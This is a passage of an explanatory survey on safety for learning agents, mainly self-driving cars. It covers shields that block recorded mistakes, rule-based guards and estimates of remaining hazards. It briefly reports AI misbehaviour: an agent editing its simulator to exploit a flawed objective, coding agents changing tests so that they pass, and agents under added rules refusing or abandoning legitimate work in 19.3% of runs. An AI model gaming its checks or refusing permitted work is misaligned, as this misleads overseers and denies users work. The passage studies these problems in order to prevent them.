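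The size of the bound depends heavily on the assumed numbers. Suppose the best possible outcome is worth 1, the safety threshold is 0.5, the level for an arbitrary goal is 0.001, and attainability is one in a million. KL is then about 4 bits, so the bound is about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte. Each halving of the 0.001 adds only about half a bit to KL. The bound would reach terabytes per outcome only if safe outcomes were extraordinarily rare. That may be true of random strings of logs and data, since most would not describe a sensible future, but the theorem doesn't prove it.

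The independence assumption is also very strong. People who learn that one fatal crash is bad don't need to learn it separately for every other crash. A second theorem therefore sorts outcomes into groups. Outcomes in the same group have the same value, and different groups are still independent. The bound keeps its form, but *a* now measures how easily the agent can reach some outcome in a group. Marklund and colleagues argue that grouping may help very little, because similar outcomes may be attainable or unattainable together. But if a group were as broad as "everyone gets home safely" and the agent could nearly always reach it, *a* would be close to 1 and the factor of a million would disappear.

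The theory also applies awkwardly to driving, because the danger it describes comes from competence. An agent that acts at random in the grid example is unlikely to do much damage, but a car that steers at random is dangerous as soon as it moves. In Kendall and colleagues' experiment, the safety driver of such a car had to intervene about every seven metres. The car must become more competent before it is safe at all, and there is the added danger that it will exploit a flawed objective.

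Marklund and colleagues conclude that, with a fixed objective of this kind, avoiding catastrophe requires limiting the agent's capability. They also prove that a limited agent can still be useful. For any amount of information above zero, there is an objective containing that much information, and a degree of optimization, with which the agent does better than an uninformed one. The proof requires only that some of the best uninformed policies sometimes turn out better than others. They call this result *Goldilocks' Law* because too much optimization leads to catastrophe and too little brings no benefit. Developers can limit optimization by keeping a policy close to an earlier one or by stopping training early. But the theorem doesn't show how to find a suitable degree of optimization, and a weaker agent also does less good.

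Their other suggested remedy is to keep revising the objective while the agent works, using feedback on its behaviour and answers to its questions. Their theorems do not cover an agent whose objective changes in this way. The theorems also leave open what happens with systems that stop learning before deployment, as many current ones do, because such systems may not be maximizing any objective by then.

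Bans on actions are not consequentialist, because they apply regardless of the outcome. But if an agent maximizes a flawed objective with its remaining actions, the theorem can still apply to those actions. Banning the grid agent from editing the simulator would stop one of its tricks. To make the agent safe, the designer would have to remove enough actions that it could no longer reach the catastrophic outcomes that score well on its objective.

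## Blocking recorded mistakes

The agent's own accidents can reveal which actions to ban. If someone records the action that caused each catastrophe, a filter can remove that action whenever the same situation comes up again. Researchers call such a filter a *shield*. It sits outside the policy, so it still works if the agent forgets the accident, and no reward can override it.

### How a shield changes a policy

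In many learning agents, the policy gives each action a probability, and the agent draws one action at random. A shield sets the probability of every unsafe action to zero before the draw and scales up the rest. Shperberg and colleagues write the new probabilities as

π_S(a|s) = π(a|s) × S(s, a) / Z,

where π(a|s) is the policy's original probability of taking action a in state s. S(s, a) is 1 if the shield allows the action and 0 if it doesn't. Z is the total original probability of the allowed actions, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

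Suppose a car is close behind a lorry and the shield blocks acceleration there. The two allowed actions have a total probability of 0.5, so Z is 0.5.

| Action | Policy's probability | Allowed? | Probability with the shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | 0.5 | No | 0 |
| Hold speed | 0.3 | Yes | 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6 |
| Brake | 0.2 | Yes | 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4 |

The car is still one and a half times as likely to hold speed as to brake. The shield removes a known mistake but does not improve the choice among the other actions. If holding speed is also catastrophic here and nobody knows it yet, the car now holds speed twice as often as before.

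A real car's throttle and steering vary continuously, so there is no short list of action probabilities to rescale. In *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards*, Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues (2026) replace an unsafe command with the nearest safe one. On their scale, 1 is full throttle and −1 is full braking. If the driving program outputs 0.6 but the rules allow at most −0.3, the car brakes at −0.3 and its steering command is unchanged.

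When the shield blocks every action, Z is zero and the formula fails, so the designer has to supply a default. Shperberg and colleagues mention doing nothing, but a car travelling at 100 km/h would then keep moving at that speed. In their driving experiments, the agent picked one of the blocked actions at random. This can repeat a recorded mistake, so a promise of "never twice" holds only in states where at least one allowed action remains. Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, allow only the least risky action, and the guard of Patiño Idarraga and colleagues stops the car. Shperberg and colleagues suggest ranking the possible crashes, for example by injury risk or impact energy, but leave this to later work.

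### ShieldPPO and its table of mistakes

Shperberg and colleagues added a simple shield to the learning algorithm PPO and called the result ShieldPPO. The shield is a table of catastrophic state-action pairs, which starts empty. When an action turns out to be catastrophic, the agent adds it to the table with the state in which it took the action, and never deletes the entry.

The table does not depend on the agent's task. If a car learns not to accelerate in a certain state while driving to the airport, it will not accelerate in that state while driving to the station either. Other agents can also copy the table, so a whole fleet can avoid a mistake that one agent has made.

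These guarantees rest on three assumptions, which Shperberg and colleagues call strong. The states must be discrete, so that the agent can recognize one it has been in before. The catastrophic pairs must fit in memory. And the agent must find out immediately after each action whether that action was catastrophic.

Saving memory can weaken the guarantee that the agent never repeats a recorded mistake. If a designer deletes entries that the agent rarely needs, the agent might repeat those mistakes. A *Bloom filter*, a compact way of storing a list, preserves the guarantee because it never misses a recorded mistake, but it also blocks some good actions because it sometimes misidentifies a safe action as a recorded mistake.

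Shperberg and colleagues tested ShieldPPO in LavaGrid, a small grid on which an agent walks from a start tile to a goal. The agent earns 10 points for reaching the goal, but stepping into lava loses 1,000 points and ends the episode. About 94% of episodes have no lava, but lava can appear in about 2 × 10²⁵ different arrangements, most of them extremely rare. The agent cannot see the lava, only a label for the current arrangement, so it can't apply what it learned about one tile to another. Each tile is meant to represent a different kind of mistake, so lava on one tile might stand for a dog running in front of a car, and lava on the next for a patch of ice.

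They ran ShieldPPO and each of its competitors five times. Two of the competitors, CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, enforce cost limits. A third, WCSAC, tries to limit the cost of the worst outcomes, and they ran it at two levels of caution.

| Learner | Policy it ended with | Repeated a mistake? |
|---|---|---|
| ShieldPPO | Optimal | Never |
| CPO | Good, but not optimal | Within 200 episodes |
| PPO | Usually stopped moving, optimal in some runs | Within 200 episodes |
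| PPO-Lagrangian | Poor, with a negative total reward | Within 200 episodes |
| WCSAC, both versions | Almost never moved | Within 200 episodes |

Only WCSAC made mistakes at a lower rate than ShieldPPO, and it did so by standing still. Leaving aside the small rewards for other steps, walking to the goal yields a higher average reward than standing still only if the agent steps into lava on fewer than about 1% of trips (10/1,010). Shperberg and colleagues suspect that PPO hit the same lava several times and learned from the repeated large losses not to move. ShieldPPO made each common mistake once, after which walking was usually safe.

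In a second test, ten agents learned at the same time. They reached the optimal policy about ten times faster with a shared table than with separate tables, and made fewer mistakes as a group. Without a shield, they never found even a good policy. In a third test, the goal could be in any of three corners, and every learner except ShieldPPO stopped moving. ShieldPPO found the optimal policy after 30,000 steps on average, because what it learned about lava on the way to one corner also applied to the other routes.

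LavaGrid is unusually well suited to a table of recorded mistakes because it has three properties that most car crashes lack: states recur exactly, no mistake resembles another, and the catastrophic action is always the last one before the episode ends.

### Finding the action that caused the crash

As with the simulated turbine, the mistake that causes a crash may come well before it. Shperberg and colleagues illustrate this with a chain of states, s₁ to sₙ, that ends in a catastrophe. The agent has two actions in each state, but both lead to the next one, so the mistake was whatever brought the agent to s₁.

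A table that recorded only the final action would not prevent any crashes here. After two crashes, it would block both actions in the state just before the end, so the agent would fall back on the default and crash anyway. A designer could extend the blocking to earlier states by also treating any state with no allowed actions as a catastrophe. But if each crash added only one entry, it would take 18 crashes to fill in a chain of ten states before the table could block the action that led into the chain.

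Rieder and colleagues show which action a shield should block by sorting states into four categories:

- In a *safe* state, every action carries an acceptable risk.
- In a *critical* state, some actions do and others don't.
- In a *dangerous* state, no action does, although nothing bad has happened yet.
- In an *unsafe* state, the violation has already occurred.

The action to block is the one that leads from a critical state into a dangerous one. In the paper's example, an agent is at position 3 and an obstacle is at position 7. If the agent keeps its speed, it moves to position 5, and from there it hits the obstacle within two steps even if it brakes. Braking at position 3 would be safe.

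To sort the states, Rieder and colleagues need a model of the environment that includes the probability of each next state. The number of steps the calculation covers also matters. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) tested shields at a crossroads where the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding but dangerous one, each 100 steps long. When the shield's calculation covered 75 steps or fewer, the agent learned to take the dangerous road and ended up in an unsafe state in 40% of episodes. When it covered at least 100 steps, the agent took the safe road and never ended up in an unsafe state.

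Without a model, an agent can try to learn from records which states are already hopeless. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (2021) calls a state a dead end if failure is certain whatever the agent does, even if it comes many steps later. The method learns one value for how surely failure follows and another for whether rescue is still possible. In a dead end these are −1 and 0. A warning is most useful just before a dead end, which may be the last chance to act. *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that earlier methods of this kind gave warnings only once the agent was well inside the dead-end zone. A shield that relied on such late warnings would block actions only after failure had become certain.

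The search is even harder when outcomes depend on chance. If an action causes a crash only one time in a hundred, 50 uses without a crash don't show that it's safe, and a single crash doesn't prove that the action caused it.

Language-model agents face the same problem in long computer tasks. *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) defines the *critical error* in a failed run as the earliest step that, if the agent had done it correctly and continued correctly, would have led to success. In 50 failed runs, people found 381 errors, about eight per run, but only one critical error in each. The agents had repaired 62% of the other errors themselves. The paper's diagnostic method checks whether the agent corrected each error and whether the error affected the outcome. It found the exact critical step in 34% of cases on average and in 24% of coding runs, which averaged about 120 steps. Newer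 models may do better, but at these rates, a shield that blocked the diagnosed step would usually block the wrong one, and the agent could still repeat the real mistake.

Shperberg and colleagues suggest two ways to better identify the action that caused a crash. Engineers with a simulator could step backwards from the crash to find the action that made it unavoidable. If crashes are rare enough, human experts could investigate each one, as they already do for plane crashes and some autonomous car crashes.

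### Why exact matches rarely happen on a road

A table of recorded mistakes is of little use if the same state never recurs, even when the mistakes were diagnosed correctly. In the driving simulator that Shperberg and colleagues used for their later work, a state includes the location, velocity and heading of the agent's car and of the ten nearest vehicles. The agent almost never met exactly the same state twice, so the table blocked almost nothing, and ShieldPPO did no better than PPO.

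Rounding the measurements would produce more matches, but it would also merge situations that need different treatment. If the car rounded distances to the nearest 20 metres, it would treat gaps of 31 and 49 metres as the same state, though accelerating might be catastrophic at one distance and sensible at the other.

Another option is to train a neural network to predict which actions are unsafe. Shperberg and colleagues did this with equal numbers of safe and unsafe examples, much as Lipton and colleagues trained their fear model. Agents with this learned shield got more reward and crashed less than plain PPO on most tasks. But the network may block a safe action or allow one that has already caused a crash, so it lacks the table's guarantee that recorded mistakes won't be repeated.

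### Rules for whole classes of mistakes

The rule-based shield of Shperberg and colleagues keeps the guarantee by storing rules instead of single state-action pairs. After each crash, a *mistake analysis entity*, which can be a person or a program, receives a record of what the agent saw and did. It identifies the mistake and returns one or more rules that each label state-action pairs as safe or unsafe. At least one of these rules must block that mistake, and none may block a safe action. The shield then blocks any action that any rule collected so far labels unsafe.

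This procedure also defines "the same mistake" precisely. Two mistakes belong to the same class if seeing either one would lead the analyst to write rules that block both, so the classes depend on the analyst. After a rear-end collision with a lorry, one expert might write a rule only about lorries, so hitting a motorcycle from behind would count as a new mistake. Another might write a rule for every kind of vehicle, so hitting the motorcycle would count as a repeat. A fleet can meet "never twice" under the first expert's rules and still have twice as many rear-end collisions as under the second's.

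Shperberg and colleagues tested the idea on six simulated driving tasks:

- driving on a highway
- merging into another lane
- letting another vehicle merge
- turning left at an intersection
- driving on a two-way road
- making a U-turn

At each step the car could speed up or slow down by 5 metres per second, change lane to the left or right, or carry on as before. After every collision during training, the program paused and sent a video and a record of the episode to an expert, one of the paper's co-authors. The expert wrote rules, as Python code or logical expressions, and then training resumed.

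The main types of mistake were hitting the vehicle ahead, colliding while changing lanes, meeting oncoming traffic, striking an object on the road, and braking so hard that the car behind could not stop. The other driver was at fault in the last case, but the expert still wrote rules to avoid it where possible. The expert needed 28 different rules over five training runs, and each run used 24 to 26 of them.

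With the rules, the rate of collisions soon fell almost to zero. The other learners did worse on nearly every task:

| Learner | Results |
|---|---|
| PPO with a large penalty for collisions | Worse than most of the others, sometimes worse than plain PPO |
| PPO-Lagrangian, with a cost limit of 0.01 | Usually earned little reward and still crashed often |
| CPO, with a cost limit of 0.01 | Matched the rule-based shield on the highway, earned the least of all at the intersection, and always hit oncoming traffic on the two-way road |
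| PPO with the learned shield | Better than plain PPO on most tasks, but clearly worse than with rules |

The comparison favours the rule-based shield because its agent had an expert who explained every crash, while the other learners received only a signal that a crash had occurred. The experiment shows that 28 well-chosen rules work better than a large penalty, but not that the shield makes better use of the same information. It also does not show how well an outside expert would do on real roads, where records are less complete.

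Ten agents that shared a set of rules made just over a tenth as many mistakes in total as ten agents that each collected their own, as one would expect if one crash is enough to block each class of mistake. Unlike in LavaGrid, sharing did not speed up learning much. The rules helped only with avoiding crashes, which took less time to learn than driving well.

### The safe-distance rule and a crash it missed

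Many of the expert's rules follow an existing standard, *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua developed at the driving-technology company Mobileye. Its rule against rear-end collisions sets a minimum distance to the vehicle ahead:

d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / (2b) − v_f² / (2B),

or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r is the speed of the rear car and v_f that of the car in front. The rear car takes ρ seconds to respond and may accelerate at up to a in the meantime. It then brakes at b or harder, while the car in front may brake as hard as B.

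Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), the response time is 1 second, a is 2, b is 4 and B is 8 metres per second squared.

1. While it responds, the rear car covers 20 + 1 = 21 metres and reaches 22 metres per second.
2. It then needs 22² / 8 = 60.5 metres to stop.
3. The front car stops within 20² / 16 = 25 metres.
4. The minimum distance is 21 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres.

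A single formula covers rear-end collisions at every speed, including many that have never happened. In the simulator, Shperberg and colleagues used it to check only one action, speeding up. The car may not speed up if it would then hit the vehicle ahead if that vehicle braked immediately and the car started braking one step later.

RSS did not cover every avoidable crash. In one episode, two other vehicles collided at an intersection, which pushed one of them in front of the agent's car, and the agent hit it. RSS assumes that vehicles move in simple, predictable ways, which was enough to predict the first collision but not how it would change the vehicles' motion. Shperberg and colleagues conclude that a car should be cautious whenever it predicts that others are about to collide, and that no set of rules written in advance will cover every such case.

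The formula also depends on its assumptions about braking. If the front car can brake at 10 m/s² instead of 8, it stops in 20 metres and the safe distance rises to 61.5 metres. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a shield with a separate monitor that detects behaviour the shield's assumptions rule out. When this happens, a program revises the shield's specification and builds a new shield. This can correct a rule before anyone crashes, provided the unexpected behaviour first appears in a harmless situation.

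### How broad a rule should be

After a car hits the back of a white lorry at 20 metres per second, an expert could forbid it to accelerate at that speed behind white lorries, but the car would then repeat the mistake behind a blue one. If the expert instead forbade acceleration whenever any vehicle was ahead, the car would never get through a town. The safe-distance rule falls between these extremes, but it can still be too cautious. If the rear car can in fact brake at 8 metres per second squared instead of 4, about 26 metres would be enough, and the extra 30 metres would mainly lead other drivers to cut in.

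A rule that blocks one form of a mistake can leave other forms open. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026), a case study of AI coding agents, recorded 118 failures over about six weeks in a personal collection of files that three agents edited daily. The most common failure was documentation that no longer matched the files. Each new automatic check stopped one form of it, and another appeared within one to nine days. After a check was added for files that must change together, outdated counts appeared, and after a check was added for counts, the next failures were references to scripts that no longer existed. These errors were costly at worst, but if fatal crashes were handled the same way, people would die from each new variant before a rule blocked it.

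A badly worded rule can be both too broad and too narrow. One of Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's filters searched commands for dangerous text, such as an instruction that discards unsaved work. Because the filter matched a command's wording rather than its effect, it blocked a harmless edit that quoted the forbidden command, but missed the real command when it had an extra option in the middle. A rule about white lorries has the same flaw, since the colour has nothing to do with the danger.

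Exceptions can make a broad rule less restrictive. *AgentGuard* (Dai and Wang, 2026) used a program to turn 461 recorded failures of coding agents into 15 rules. Each rule specifies when it applies, what it forbids, when the forbidden action is allowed, and what to do instead. For example, an agent fixing a bug must not change a test to make it pass, unless its task is to correct the test. Instead, it should repair the code and run the test again.

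Dai and Wang then ran Claude Haiku 4.5 on 100 new tasks, each with a step designed to provoke a mistake. The agent attempted each task three times with the rules and three times without. With the rules, the share of runs with abnormal behaviour fell from 69.0% to 26.7%, and the share of fully successful runs rose from 21.7% to 35.0%. But the agent also refused or abandoned legitimate work in 19.3% of runs with the rules, which it never did without them. These rules are written instructions, so the agent can still ignore them. A shield that enforced them would prevent more mistakes, but it would also force the agent to follow badly drawn rules.

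Driving guards have a similar drawback. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues placed five fixed rules, one based on RSS, between a trained driving program and the controls of a simulated car. Their collision rule considers only obstacles near the car's planned path. A simpler rule covering a fixed area ahead would brake for parked cars at the kerb and oncoming traffic on bends. The table shows the results on routes with unfamiliar hazards.

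| Share of routes with… | Without the guard | With the guard |
|---|---|---|
| A collision with a pedestrian | 6.3% | 3.0% |
| A collision with a vehicle | 4.7% | 3.3% |
| A collision with a fixed obstacle | 15.0% | 7.7% |
| Driving that was too slow | 72.3% | 92.0% |

The car completed 81.3% of these routes cleanly with the guard, compared with 70.7% without it. On familiar routes, where the program already drove well, the rate fell from 93.3% to 92.3%. Accepting some slowness to avoid hitting pedestrians is a good trade, because slowness is usually a costly error and hitting a pedestrian is a catastrophe. Almost half of the pedestrian collisions still happened with the guard, partly because it can act only on what the car's sensors and software detect.

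Some recent systems have also begun to write rules themselves instead of relying on an expert. In *AIR* (2026), a language-model agent that has caused an incident describes the risky behaviour and writes a rule against it. The system checks later plans against the rule before the agent uses any tool. *EvoPlan* (2026) derives rules from recorded driving data and uses them to shield driving programs that were not used to produce the rules. Both approaches could make rules much easier to write, but they still require a decision about how broadly each rule should apply. If an automated system makes that decision badly, the error could spread to a whole fleet at once.

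### Shields that loosen as well as tighten

A shield that only adds prohibitions keeps any mistaken ones forever, and it may also keep rules the agent no longer needs. When Hassanzadeh Aliabadi replayed old failures with a newer model, three of the four whose replays were completed did not recur, even without the fix. But each was run only three times, which is far too few to justify removing a rule against a fatal mistake. If a failure still happened in 10% of runs, three runs would miss it 73% of the time.

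Brorholt and colleagues developed a shield that can loosen as evidence accumulates. The designer knows which states can follow each action but not how likely they are. As the agent learns, the program estimates a range for each probability and regularly recalculates the shield. Suppose the estimated risk of an action is 10–30% and the limit is 20%. A cautious shield uses the upper figure and blocks the action. If more data narrows the range to 10–15%, the shield allows the action.

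But the hot stove effect can keep such a shield too strict, because the agent collects no data on actions it never takes. In one test, an aircraft had to keep clear of another. The shield favoured the agent's first route because it had the most data there, and the final policy was unsafe in 8.3% of episodes, compared with 7.3% for an agent with no shield. In another test, an agent had to pass close to a gravity well without falling in. Without a shield, it fell in almost every time. The adaptive shield reduced this to 3.9% of episodes, but an agent with a shield based on the true probabilities was about as safe and earned more than twice as much.

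Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, proved that when some risk is allowed, no shield can both keep the total risk below a limit in every case and leave every sufficiently safe policy alone. Their argument applies to a simple driving example. Suppose the limit is a one-in-a-million risk of a crash per trip. Traffic sends the car down road A on half its trips and road B on the other half, and each road has a shortcut with a two-in-a-million risk. A policy that takes the shortcut on only one of the roads has a total risk of one in a million, which is acceptable, but a policy that takes it on both roads exceeds the limit.

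When the car is on road A, the shield cannot observe what the policy would have done on road B. Allowing both shortcuts permits the policy that is too risky, but blocking either one interferes with a policy that was safe enough. Banning all risk avoids this dilemma because there is no permitted risk to divide between the roads, but Heck and colleagues point out that such a ban may block most actions.

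They also built shields that start strict and allow more as they process records of what an agent has done, while always keeping the total risk within the limit. ShieldPPO instead allows everything at first and blocks more after each catastrophe. Starting strict can prevent even the first accident, but it requires an accurate model of the environment, which ShieldPPO doesn't need.

Brorholt and colleagues, who lack such a model, let their agent explore outside the shield. In 5% of steps, it picks at random from all available actions, including blocked ones. This helps correct a shield that is too cautious, but the agent may repeat an action that has already caused a catastrophe. A designer who wants to combine this kind of exploration with "never twice" would have to distinguish actions blocked for lack of data from those that have already led to a crash, and let the agent try only the first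 kind.

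## How fast accidents decline when no mistake is repeated

Shperberg and colleagues expect a fleet that never repeats a mistake to become "monotonically safer over time". A short calculation supports this, but the improvement can be fast or slow. If most of the danger comes from a few common hazards, the fleet soon learns to avoid them all. If it comes from very many rare ones, the accident rate can stay almost the same for millions of trips.

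### One accident per hazard

Let hazard i be a kind of situation that the fleet's cars cannot yet handle, such as a dog running out from behind a van. It occurs on each trip with probability p_i, independently of earlier trips. The first time it occurs, it causes an accident. Engineers then fix the problem in every car, so it never causes another.

The chance that hazard i has not occurred in T trips is (1 − p_i)^T. It has therefore caused one accident with probability 1 − (1 − p_i)^T, and otherwise none. Adding up all the hazards gives the expected number of accidents after T trips:

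Σ[1 − (1 − p_i)^T].

Hazard i causes an accident on the next trip only if it has never occurred before and occurs now. The expected number of accidents on the next trip is therefore

Σ p_i(1 − p_i)^T.

When this number is small, it is close to the chance of an accident on that trip. Every term shrinks as T grows, so the expected rate always falls. The first trip lowers it by Σ p_i² on average, because hazard i occurs with probability p_i, and fixing it removes a risk of p_i from every later trip. If the same total risk is split equally among ten times as many hazards, this first improvement is a tenth as large.

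Two hypothetical worlds both start at 1 accident per 100 trips. One has ten hazards, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an accident on any trip. The other has a million hazards, each with a 1 in 100 million chance.

| Trips so far | Ten hazards: accidents so far | Ten hazards: current rate | Million hazards: accidents so far | Million hazards: current rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6 | 1 in 272 | 10 | 1 in 100 |
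| 10,000 | 10 | 1 in 2.2 million | 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 1 million | 10 | Practically zero | 9,950 | 1 in 101 |
| 100 million | 10 | Practically zero | 632,000 | 1 in 272 |
| 1 billion | 10 | Practically zero | Almost 1 million | 1 in 2.2 million |

A fleet that never fixed anything would have about 100 accidents in 10,000 trips in either world. The "never twice" rule prevents 90 of them when there are ten hazards, but an average of only 0.005 when there are a million. In the million-hazard world, a fleet that never breaks the rule has had some 632,000 accidents after 100 million trips, and its accident rate is still 37% of what it was at the start.

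Shperberg and colleagues themselves assume a mixture, in which some events are fairly frequent and others will probably never recur.

### The worst case and the cases in between

Software engineers studied the same problem long before self-driving cars, with bugs in place of road hazards. Bishop and Bloomfield, in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, worked out which bugs contribute most to the failures that remain after a long period of use. Very common bugs have almost certainly come to light by then, and very rare ones seldom cause trouble. The worst are those that occur about once in T trips, to put it in terms of driving. Each of these contributes about 1/(eT) to the remaining rate, where e is about 2.718. With N hazards in total, the rate after T trips is therefore at most

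N / (eT).

The million-hazard world reaches this limit after 100 million trips, when each of its hazards has a probability of exactly 1/T. After 10,000 trips, the ten-hazard world has a much lower accident rate than the limit, which is 1 accident in about 2,700 trips. Bishop and Bloomfield also tested the limit on a set of programs containing 31 known faults, and most of the observed times to failure were at least as long as it predicted. On a road, however, nobody knows the number of hazards, N. If there were infinitely many, each infinitely rare, fixing them after accidents would never lower the accident rate.

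Real hazards surely differ in frequency. Suppose 2 hazards each occur on 1 in 1,000 trips, 20 on 1 in 10,000, and so on up to 20,000 on 1 in 10 million. Each of these five groups accounts for a fifth of the starting accident rate, which is again 1 in 100. The rate falls to 65% of its starting value after 10,000 trips, 45% after 100,000 and 25% after a million. Each further drop of 20 percentage points takes ten times as much driving, so a company that projected its early progress in a straight line would be far too optimistic.

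For software, the truth may also lie between the extremes. In a later paper, *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, Bishop and Bloomfield cite research suggesting that the failure rates of bugs follow a *log-normal* distribution, which means that the logarithms of the rates form a bell curve. The rates can therefore range over many powers of ten. Road hazards may not follow the same pattern.

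### The Good–Turing estimate

A fleet operator can estimate how much danger is left without knowing how many hazards exist. The *Good–Turing estimate*, named after the statistician I. J. Good and Alan Turing, is the number of hazards the fleet has met exactly once divided by the number of trips.

This works because a trip picked at random from T + 1 trips can stand in for the next one. A hazard on that trip is new if it occurred on none of the others, and so exactly once in all. The expected number of hazards met exactly once in T + 1 trips is Σ(T + 1)p_i(1 − p_i)^T. Dividing by T + 1 gives the formula for accidents on the next trip. The match is exact on average, whatever the probabilities are. The fleet has made only T trips, so the operator uses those, which adds a small error. Lee and Böhme (2024) explain in *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* that the estimate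 then gives the average danger one trip earlier.

After 10,000 trips in the ten-hazard world, the fleet has met each hazard about ten times and has almost certainly met none of them just once, so the estimate is zero. In the million-hazard world, it has met about 100 hazards, nearly all of them just once. The estimate is 100/10,000, or 1%, so the danger has hardly changed.

The operator has to keep recording hazards after fixing them. If another dog runs out and the car now brakes in time, that counts as a second meeting. Each hazard causes only one accident, so an operator who counted only accidents would record every hazard exactly once and conclude that the ten-hazard world still had a rate of 1 in 1,000 after 10,000 trips.

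Software testers use the same estimate to decide when to stop. *STADS* (2018) describes a test that fed randomly altered files to an image-processing program and recorded which path each file took through the code. After 12 hours and 63.6 million files, 447 paths had come up exactly once, so the chance that the next file would take a new path was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours and 124.8 million files, 95 paths had come up exactly once, and the chance had fallen to about 0.8 in a million. No file had crashed the program, and a crash would have counted as something new, so these figures were also upper estimates of the chance that the next file would cause the first crash.

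The estimate can be imprecise when there are few trips. According to *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017), the estimate's average squared error after T trips is about 0.61/T in the worst case. After 10,000 trips, the typical error would then be about 0.8 percentage points, nearly as large as the 1% danger in this example. In the million-hazard world, the error would be only about 0.1 points. A fleet can also miss rare hazards by luck, so an estimate of zero does not prove safety.

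The result also depends on what counts as the same hazard. In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) extended the estimate to situations that a system has met fewer than a chosen number of times, and applied it to wearable motion sensors. Dividing 14 activities by the tilt of the sensor and the intensity of movement gave them 78 situations and a larger share of poorly covered ones. With a still finer division, about 95% of use fell into situations with fewer than five examples. Merging situations lowers the estimate. If an operator filed every crash under "collision", there would soon be no hazards met exactly once, and the estimated danger would be zero even if the cars kept crashing in new ways. Pal and colleagues also suggest weighting each situation by how serious a failure there would be.

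### Koopman's heavy-tail argument

Philip Koopman argued in *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018) that rare events may limit how safe road testing can make a self-driving car. He uses the term *surprise* for an event that the developers did not think of, and imagines a car that meets a dangerous surprise every million miles on average. If there are 100 possible surprises, each occurring once in 100 million miles, a billion miles of testing will reveal each about ten times, and with luck engineers will fix them all. If there are 100,000, each occurring once in 100 billion miles, the same testing will reveal only 1% of them. Fixing those extends the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

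A distribution with a *heavy tail* contains so many rare events that their combined risk is too large to ignore. Koopman wrote in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) that if road hazards have such a distribution, driving until something fails and then fixing it may never make self-driving cars acceptably safe.

We can expect a huge number of hazards, partly because ordinary things combine in so many ways. Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* gives the example of a person with a hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross if they want to, and then go. If the person is a construction worker holding the sign, the car should wait until the worker turns it round. The training data may contain plenty of people, poles and stop signs but not this combination. Road conditions and local customs also change,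 which adds new hazards while engineers are fixing old ones.

These examples make a heavy tail plausible but do not measure it, and Koopman put a question mark after the phrase in his 2018 slides. A fleet's own records could help show whether the tail is heavy. If it is, a large share of the recorded hazards should be ones the fleet has met only once, even after many trips. Koopman's post *Surprise Metrics (Metrics Episode 12)* (2020) recommends tracking how often surprises occur, including near misses and odd behaviour that did no harm. If surprises still occur every hour in testing, they will probably occur about as often just after the cars go into service.

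A heavy tail also matters only if its total risk is already too high. If a million rare hazards together caused one accident in 100 million trips, few people would mind that the rate hardly improved. Koopman accepts that engineers need to catch only enough rare cases for people to tolerate the remaining risk, but he doubts that robotaxis have reached that point.

He also wants cars to recognise when they are in an unfamiliar situation and respond safely. In the formula, this lowers each p_i. If cars got through half of all new hazards without an accident, the accident rate would halve from the first trip. In the million-hazard world, fixing hazards one by one would take 69 million trips to halve the rate.

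### Broader fixes, simulation and shared experience

The most direct reply to the heavy-tail argument is to fix a whole class of hazards after one accident. If each fix in the million-hazard world covered 1,000 similar hazards, there would in effect be 1,000 hazards, each with a probability of 1 in 100,000. There could then be at most 1,000 accidents, and after a million trips the accident rate would be 1 in 2.2 million instead of 1 in 101. Koopman agrees that generalising from recorded events to classes will help. Shperberg and colleagues found 28 rules were enough for their rule-based shield in a simulator, but the simulated traffic was much less varied than a real city's.

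Simulation lets cars meet hazards without hurting anyone. If a simulator reproduces hazard i as often as the real road does, S simulated trips change its term in the accident rate to

p_i(1 − p_i)^(S + T).

A billion simulated trips would make the million-hazard world as safe as 10,000 real trips would make the ten-hazard world. But S is zero for any hazard that the simulator leaves out. If it left out half the hazards, the accident rate on real roads would start at 1 in 200, and more of the same simulation would not lower it. Koopman makes the same objection, that a simulation tests only what its designers have thought of. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) add in *Credible Autonomy Safety Argumentation* that engineers who fix bugs until a simulation passes have removed only the bugs those tests can find. Very slightly different bugs may remain.

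A simulator can also make rare events common. If the dog runs out on one simulated trip in 100 instead of one in 100 million, a thousand trips are almost certain to include it. O'Kelly et al. (2018) used this idea in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-Event Simulation* to estimate the accident risk on a simulated highway 2 to 20 times faster than with ordinary random sampling. Generative models can now produce dangerous scenes that nobody has filmed, so a simulator could include dangers its designers didn't list. However, *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026) warns that a model guided to generate dangerous scenes may keep producing a narrow range of them. Koopman expects generated data to help with some unusual combinations but not to solve the problem.

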